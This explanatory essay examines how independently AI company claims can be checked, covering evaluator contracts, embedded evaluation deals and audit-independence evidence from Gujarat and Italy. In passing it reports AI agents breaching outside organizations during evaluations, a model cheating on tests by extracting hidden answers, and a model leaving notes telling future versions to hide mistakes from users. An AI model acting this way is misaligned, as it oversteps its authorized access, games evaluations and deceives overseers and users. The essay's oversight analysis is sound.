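In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" rather than assists with. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, with people still supervising the work. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was rating work it had helped to do. Anthropic also ran the study, was its subject, and controlled access to the evidence.

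Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*, argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so measuring it requires direct evidence from companies. A company that uses a model as the rater can also classify far more work than its staff could read.

The direction of any bias in the index is hard to guess. A high figure would make Claude look capable and support Anthropic's public case for slowing AI development, while a low one would suggest that its models are far from the company's own threshold for automated research. Claude might also tend to overrate work by Claude, even if no one at Anthropic wanted a particular answer.

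Five days after the index came out, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 system card that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". It also reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Both statements are compatible with the 26% figure, because a model can lead many routine projects without replacing the people who decide what to study. Outsiders would need to see the rated projects to check this explanation. Having outside reviewers rate a random sample of the same work, without knowing Claude's ratings, would be a simple improvement.

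### The funder who could see the exam

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, and had access to many of the problems and their solutions. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Readers learned about the funding at around the same time, and Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's access in January 2025.

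OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's math benchmark, and had access to much of it before testing its own model on it. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. OpenAI may well have kept its word, but outsiders could not confirm it.

Epoch responded by preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. This holdout set makes the promise testable, because a model that had memorized answers should do much worse on problems whose answers the company never had. Disclosing the funding earlier would have warned readers, but it wouldn't have let them make this comparison.

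In June, Epoch AI (2026) released a corrected edition of the benchmark, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Keeping the problems private makes it harder for models to train on the answers, but it also prevents most mathematicians from spotting mistakes. In September, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on the 43 corrected problems in the hardest tier, up from a best score of about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it is now too easy to distinguish between the best models.

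### When incidents become public

Companies also hold most of the evidence about what their models do during training and testing. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that act on their own over many steps) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Two outside testers found separate incidents involving OpenAI's models that month and told the company about them (OpenAI, 2026).

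| Incident | OpenAI learned that its models were involved | First public account | Who published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Evaluation by Irregular, a testing company | 29 July | 4 August | OpenAI |
| Evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute | 3 August | 4 August | OpenAI and the institute |

OpenAI published its first account of the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, a day after making the connection, but earlier warning signs took much longer to become public. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says a team at OpenAI had noticed in May that agents meant to be isolated were communicating with each other. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The public learned of these events only after the breach,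 and might never have learned of them if the agents had not reached another company.

An AI system accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not receive a report of it until September. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during evaluations that dated back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

A long gap between an incident and its disclosure may mean that the company discovered the incident late, which suggests poor monitoring, or that it delayed reporting it, which suggests reluctance. The gap alone doesn't prove that the company hid something, so outsiders need the dates of both discovery and disclosure to tell what went wrong. OpenAI gave both dates for the two evaluations it disclosed in August.

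Companies also judge which incidents to report. Like the robotaxi staff who estimated the damage to the bumper, OpenAI's staff make this judgment themselves. Under the company's framework, they investigate a possible incident, assess its severity, and analyze whether the law requires them to report it.

### How specific are the promises?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organization that studies how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing anything new.

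The companies did especially badly at stating how much risk they would accept. All twelve scored below 25%, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining a measurable condition. Many also said that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, which is too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has broken its promise.

These scores measure what companies wrote down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ and that scoring involves judgment. Several companies have also revised their frameworks since. A high score wouldn't show that a company's models are safe. Boeing and the FAA followed a detailed certification process for the 737 MAX, and the plane was still unsafe. Low scores are more informative, because a company that hasn't clearly written down its limits can change them without anyone noticing.

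### Changing the rules

Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Changing a framework is often reasonable, since companies write thresholds for models that don't exist yet. A change is more worrying when a company makes it just as the rule is about to constrain it.

Anthropic's change to its CB-2 threshold is a hard case. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' policies, reports that the threshold previously focused on whether a model could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and now depends on whether it could replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification and recorded it in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in late May 2026. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced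 attackers but did not cross CB-2.

A model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist, so the new threshold looks harder to meet. Mythos 5 might have crossed the old threshold, or at least come closer to it. Anthropic may have intended the stricter meaning all along, and the new definition is more precise. For a year or so after any such change, the company could help settle the matter by reporting whether each new model would have crossed the old threshold.

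OpenAI reached one of its thresholds before it had written the rules for it. Its main framework, the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, doesn't specify safeguards for a model at the "Critical" level, because OpenAI intended to update it before any model got that far. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hadn't updated the framework when it declared GPT-6 Astra to be Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026. In August, OpenAI had announced new safeguards and a coming update, and it slowed some training in the meantime. Astra therefore had protections, but OpenAI designed them when it already had the model and a launch was approaching.

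The advocacy group also calls OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. The older framework commits the company to working with third parties on evaluations, while the new one only allows for it. OpenAI says the new framework meets the baseline requirements of several laws and the older one still applies. Both accounts can be true, but the critics worry that OpenAI faces legal penalties for breaking the weaker document and mostly embarrassment for breaking the stronger one.

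In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its best-known promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A serious argument for the change is that a pause by one company may hand the lead to a less careful one, but competitors were just as likely to keep going when Anthropic made the pledge. People who relied on the pledge had no say in the change.

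Some changes have made companies easier to check. Anthropic found it difficult to show that its models were below an earlier threshold for automated AI research, so it committed to reporting on the risk of sabotage by its models instead. It did this to avoid relying on what it called "difficult and subjective assessments" of their capabilities. METR (2026) then reviewed an unredacted version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists the changes to the company's thresholds for AI research and novel weapons, which partly answers the complaint that companies change their policies without recording the changes.

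The company's judgment still plays a large part in these reports. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of that model's system card, thezvi complains that the autonomy tests are "fully saturated" and that Anthropic is "going on vibes". When every new model gets nearly full marks, the tests can no longer show which models are dangerous, and the company has to rely on its own staff's impressions.

### Findings against the company's interest

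Companies sometimes act on bad results. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. Reuters (2026) relayed the Wall Street Journal's report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

This is better evidence than a critical paragraph in a system card, because giving up a major release is a large sacrifice. It shows that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a launch. But the decision followed a summer of embarrassing incidents, and another incident soon after a launch would also have badly hurt the company. It is harder to know whether the same result would have stopped the release a year earlier, when few people were watching.

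There is some evidence that OpenAI has delayed models before. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Not For Private Gain reports this testimony even though it weakens the group's case against the company. The group also notes that the public doesn't know when or why the delays happened, and that Kolter is the only member of the nonprofit's board who doesn't also sit on the company's board.

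Anthropic has published unfavorable findings about its own models. In July 2026 it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from Claude Opus 5 acting against its makers' intentions as "very low". By September it had raised the rating to "low" for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models.

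Readers may have to look for unfavorable results. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, highlights the model's record score on the company's own audit of behavior. The system card also reports that, when tested without its usual additional safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this result, but far more people will read the announcement than the card.

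Outsiders know of one shelved model and two formal delays at OpenAI. They don't know how many other models the company assessed over the same period, or how many narrowly passed. A company could tell them by announcing each assessment when it begins and publishing the outcome even if it never releases the model, as in a register of drug trials.

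## How independent are the evaluators AI companies invite in?

If a company announced every assessment, outsiders could count its tests, but the company would still be running them. AI companies also invite outside evaluators to test their models, and often cite the results in system cards. How much those results should add to a reader's confidence depends on who chose the evaluator, who paid, who set the scope, who granted access, and who could stop publication.

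### What OpenAI's contracts require

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with evaluators. Evaluators may publish noncommercial research if OpenAI approves the publication in writing and the research reveals no confidential information without permission. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that isn't public on the planned publication date, and the evaluator's own work based on those outputs.

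That definition treats each version of a model separately. If an evaluator finds an early version of a model lying to its users, and OpenAI releases a later version instead, the finding stays confidential because the public never received the version that lied. One excerpt also makes the contract's terms confidential, so an evaluator who signed it couldn't have told readers about the approval clause without OpenAI's permission.

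OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause it published doesn't limit its approval to those grounds. Another clause ends confidentiality after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret, but by then the company will usually have replaced the model.

OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, in money or free use of its models, though some decline payment. It says payment never depends on the results. That rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator who wants another contract still has a reason to please OpenAI.

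Invited work can still change what a company does. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI asked outside organizations to review its methods, because few could have repeated such a large experiment. It changed the experiment in response, listed the recommendations it had adopted, and gave its reasons for rejecting the others, so readers could see where the company and its reviewers had disagreed.

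### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how such terms work in practice. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

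METR considered neither figure reliable. It still concluded, partly from other test scores OpenAI had shared, that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's evaluation report. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that these teams would check for confidential material and leave its conclusions about safety alone. It also says it changed no conclusion or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

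METR had little to gain by drawing attention to OpenAI's power over its report, so its account is believable. But that account covers only changes made after OpenAI's review. An evaluator who knows that a company's lawyers will read a draft may write it more cautiously from the start, perhaps without noticing. The informal understanding would also be harder to keep if METR reached a conclusion that could delay a major launch.

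METR also pointed out a limit that better contract terms wouldn't remove. Future models might appear better behaved because they had learned to hide their misbehavior. METR said a traditional pre-release test can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

### What other companies allow

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked companies about outside testing of a recent model.

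| | OpenAI | Zhipu AI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned outside testing before release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Longest continuous access | More than two weeks | More than three weeks | None |
| Deepest access | Model not trained to refuse harmful requests | Model with safety filters off | None |
| Evaluators could publish without approval | Only tests of the public model | In some cases | Not applicable |

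OpenAI also said that it had the final say over what went into its system cards. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, reported more generous terms, including a commitment to reproduce some outside reports in full. But it declined to name its evaluators, so nobody can check its claims with them.

Evaluators may also get less time than they need. KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate GPT-6 Astra in five business days and received four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, so the short schedule limited what it could find without OpenAI having to forbid any particular test.

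Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluator METR test internal models and review non-public evidence about whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies. METR published its findings in May 2026 as the Frontier Risk Report. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says none of them had editorial control over the public report.

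Google has also addressed the problem that a company can see an evaluator's questions and prepare its model for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind employees who describe an evaluation in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hiding the prompts would have prevented the worry about OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, but it doesn't affect who picks the evaluator or what the evaluator may publish.

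### The September pledges

OpenAI had already let evaluators into its offices that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

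OpenAI let METR staff and a Redwood employee working for METR spend six days in its offices investigating the Hugging Face breach, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all leading AI companies to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess whether its models behaved as intended. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

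Anthropic announced its first partner six days later. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

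Anthropic will fund Accenture's safety evaluation work directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make an embedded evaluator independent. They opposed payments that depend on an evaluator's findings, but they didn't demand that companies stop paying evaluators altogether. They also said an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it evaluates. Accenture appears to fail that test because it also works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, as KPBS reports.

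### Three dismissals at OpenAI

While Anthropic was recruiting outsiders, OpenAI was investigating three of its own safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In early October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed all three and accused them of mishandling confidential information, including sharing some with an outside safety organization.

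OpenAI says it dismissed three safety researchers for violating clear policies on sensitive information, and that raising safety concerns had nothing to do with it. In a 9 October statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter. OpenAI did not describe the breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

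The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company told him he was talking too much to outside safety organizations.

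*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a later Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, adds that OpenAI was looking for the source of a news story about the design of its Astra model. Balesni said investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood employee who had worked for METR, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. OpenAI said it hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking confidential information.

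Wang's account differs from the other two. She said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She also said she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. OpenAI said the access itself wasn't the problem.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI holds the results of its investigation, and the disappearing messages may have included evidence that would have helped either side. The company needs to protect its trade secrets, and a real leak could justify a dismissal even if the person responsible was also an inconvenient critic. But dismissing METR's main contact without a written explanation would make other employees nervous whatever the reason. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organizations. He wants companies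 to write clear rules for those conversations, which would help careful employees and make real violations easier to identify.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Both companies had meanwhile been negotiating with evaluators over what the evaluators could publish. They had sought significant control because they feared losing trade secrets, but Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 14 October, METR proposed that companies should allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced an agreement with METR the next day.

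Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them.

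Anthropic can still require narrow redactions of customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. The design could matter for safety, because some designs may make a model's reasoning harder to read. But METR can publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. If METR says a missing passage was important, readers can lower their confidence.

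Anthropic is developing three levels of terms for outside evaluators. At the lowest level, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The middle level gives an evaluator more information and lets it publish without approval, subject to redactions. The top level, which only METR has reached, adds access similar to an employee's.

At the lowest level, SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It also helped build some of the virology tests that Anthropic uses, so it may be reviewing conclusions that depend partly on its own work.

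Evaluators with good access may still rely on evidence that readers can't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined an earlier Anthropic risk report. For this work, METR saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions, so readers can see which conclusions require trusting METR, although they can't check the evidence themselves.

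### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe what each organization will do.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it and will have access to samples of the model's work, versions of the model saved during training, and records from OpenAI's monitoring. The two organizations have also provisionally agreed on another test of that monitoring.

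Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps and possible improvements. This could be valuable, since OpenAI's safety claims depend on those tests, but Transluce won't make a general judgment about whether the models are safe.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If OpenAI directs the project, much of the work would count as first-party under the ISO/IEC definition, though it could still make the models safer.

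Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, has the most detailed public terms. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models try to subvert the company's controls by secretly working against what their developers intend. OpenAI had previously reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes instructing future versions to hide mistakes from users.

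Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
2. Strong tests do not provoke models into subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

If Apollo finds nothing, how much that means will depend on the fourth claim, because a model whose reasoning nobody can read could attempt subversion without leaving obvious signs in the records Apollo examines for the third claim. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on testing, internal use and detection.

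OpenAI will give Apollo the relevant code, data and training records, and will let it question versions of models saved during training. But the access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or threaten its intellectual property, but it agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavorable.

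OpenAI may redact confidential evidence for a conclusion in Apollo's reports, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding makes it look bad. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo may also describe the conditions and limits of its work. Under the contract language OpenAI published a year earlier, an evaluator would have needed permission to describe them.

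### What happens when an employee talks

The rules on talking to employees are stricter. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo over lunch that her team stopped running a test after a model began to fail it. If she isn't on OpenAI's list of staff approved to speak with Apollo, the evaluators must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with her. She may prefer to say nothing, especially if she thinks Korbak lost his job for talking to METR.

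If Apollo does hear the whole story, it can't publish it on her word alone. It must either find independent evidence, such as records showing when the test stopped, or obtain a formal attestation from OpenAI confirming what she said. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

This system has some advantages. Employees can misremember or misunderstand another team's work, and attestation makes the company officially responsible for a statement. OpenAI also has a reason not to refuse, because readers could reasonably suspect that the missing statement was unfavorable. But the process works only for facts that employees are willing to mention. The FAA didn't know to ask about the redesign of MCAS, and an evaluator may similarly need a worried engineer to tell it which records to request.

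### Does OpenAI's program meet Altman's pledge?

Critics say this isn't the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to abandon quietly.

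OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and there is a process for obtaining statements about what they learn informally. The company linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge.

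The November agreements don't meet the pledge on any ordinary reading. Employees can discuss their work with colleagues without their employer first approving a list of names, and they can usually read some internal messages. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer, though it also excludes some information. But OpenAI's terms are a first phase, and Apollo called its project an ambitious first step toward broader access. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short, which seems fair. If OpenAI still uses approved lists of employees after the first projects end, they will be harder to describe as a temporary precaution.

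### Five questions

The table answers the same five questions for each arrangement. The last column shows how many the company alone decided, so a lower number means more independence. A right to redact doesn't count as a right to stop publication. Where some answers are unclear or unsettled, the number is a minimum.

| Arrangement | Chose evaluator | Paid | Set scope | Granted access | Could stop publication | Company alone |
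|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract terms | OpenAI | OpenAI, unless declined | Both | OpenAI | OpenAI | 4 |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | METR | METR | OpenAI | OpenAI, for some conclusions | 3 |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI | METR for its part | Unclear | OpenAI | OpenAI could redact | 2 or more |
| METR's four-company report | Both | METR | METR | Companies | No one, but companies could withhold evidence | 1 |
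| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Unsettled | Anthropic | Unsettled | 3 or more |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic | Anthropic | 3 or more |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR | METR | Anthropic | No one, but Anthropic can redact | 2 |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Both | OpenAI | No one, but OpenAI can redact | 2 or more |
| METR at OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI | METR | Both | OpenAI | OpenAI can redact | 2 |
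| Goodfire and Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI | OpenAI can redact | 2 or more |

The scores don't measure depth of access. METR has the same score at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it can investigate Anthropic's practices in general. At OpenAI, it starts with a single training run. The table also treats all redactions alike. In the summer, METR and Redwood couldn't independently tell readers what OpenAI had removed, whereas Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

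Evaluators' publication rights have improved the most. Under OpenAI's 2025 contract terms, evaluators needed the company's approval to publish anything about an unreleased model. By the following autumn, Anthropic had given up its veto over what METR published, and OpenAI had agreed not to redact Apollo's findings just because they were unfavorable. The companies have conceded much less on access. In every arrangement they control the systems and records, and they almost always pick the evaluator.

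METR has gone furthest in avoiding company money. It says it accepts no payment for its evaluations and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. But OpenAI could have blocked some of its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also relies on companies for access to unreleased models and free computing power, which it admits gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The field is so small that most people with the right skills will know someone at the companies they evaluate.

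An evaluator who dislikes the terms can refuse the work, but the company can then invite someone less demanding or nobody at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". That is a little too strong, since METR obtained publication rights that Anthropic had resisted. But it got them a month after Anthropic publicly promised to let evaluators in, when failing to reach an agreement would have been embarrassing. A less famous evaluator negotiating without that pressure would probably have had to accept weaker terms.

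## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

A company that picks its own evaluator can pick a lenient one, and evaluators who want the work know that. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers changed how factories got their pollution auditors, then sent other people to remeasure the same pollution.

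### How factories hired their auditors

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit system in 1996. Each year, a factory likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay a certified audit firm, which had to send a team for about a day in each of three seasons. The team measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, then reported to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the rules, an audit firm couldn't work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports.

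Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those fees, some auditors were probably inventing readings. One official recalled a "gut feeling" about the auditors but "no proof", according to HKS Case Program (2016). In 2005 a group of factory owners sued to end the audit system, complaining that the board never did anything with the reports, but they eventually lost.

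### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, instead of a fee from the factory.
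3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these checks would happen but not when.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at a sample of factories still under the old rules. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. The percentages below are approximate.

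| Readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that by about 80%.

The false readings clustered just below the limit. For airborne particles, auditors under the old rules reported 73% of readings at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the repeat checks found only 19% in that range. The auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, and the repeat checks found 59%. A reading slightly below the limit lets a factory pass and looks more believable than a very low one.

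In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms were less likely to report a factory as compliant when they audited it under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. An evaluator's good record under one contract is therefore limited evidence of how it will behave under another.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those under the old ones. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network to which the researchers belong, puts the drop at 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The estimated drop depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings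 roughly halves it, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. These factories had the most to lose from an honest audit because the board was much more likely to punish extreme violations. In over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the factory or ordered the utility to cut off its power. It did so in less than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% above the limit. Without a regulator willing to act on the reports, better auditing would probably have reduced pollution much less.

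### What the experiment can't separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. No group of factories had only random assignment of auditors, and none kept choosing its own auditors while a central pool paid them. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that having someone other than the company pay the auditor would be enough on its own.

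The researchers think each change depended on the others to work. If nobody repeats the readings, a factory can bribe a randomly assigned auditor. An auditor can't do honest work for a fee that doesn't cover the laboratory bill. And if a central pool pays the auditors but factories still choose them, the lenient ones will still get the most work.

The evidence on the separate parts is weaker. Reported pollution jumped at factories under the new rules just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at factories under the old rules after a recent surprise check. Higher pay probably did little by itself, because audit firms working under both systems had the extra money and still reported less honestly where they didn't expect anyone to check.

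An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Italian mayors chose the auditors of their own towns' budgets until a 2011 law introduced random assignment. The law was part of a larger austerity package, but Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* explains that each town switched only when its current auditor's term ended, while the rest of the package took effect at once. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could therefore compare towns that had switched with towns that hadn't. Randomly assigned auditors led to larger budget surpluses and debt repayments, mostly because towns raised more in taxes.

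The effect was largest in towns where the old system had put auditors at the greatest risk of capture by mayors. It was also larger when the new auditor had more expertise, so there may be a trade-off between choosing a stranger and choosing someone who knows what to look for. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances rather than the accuracy of the audits, but her results are still good evidence that the choice of auditor matters by itself.

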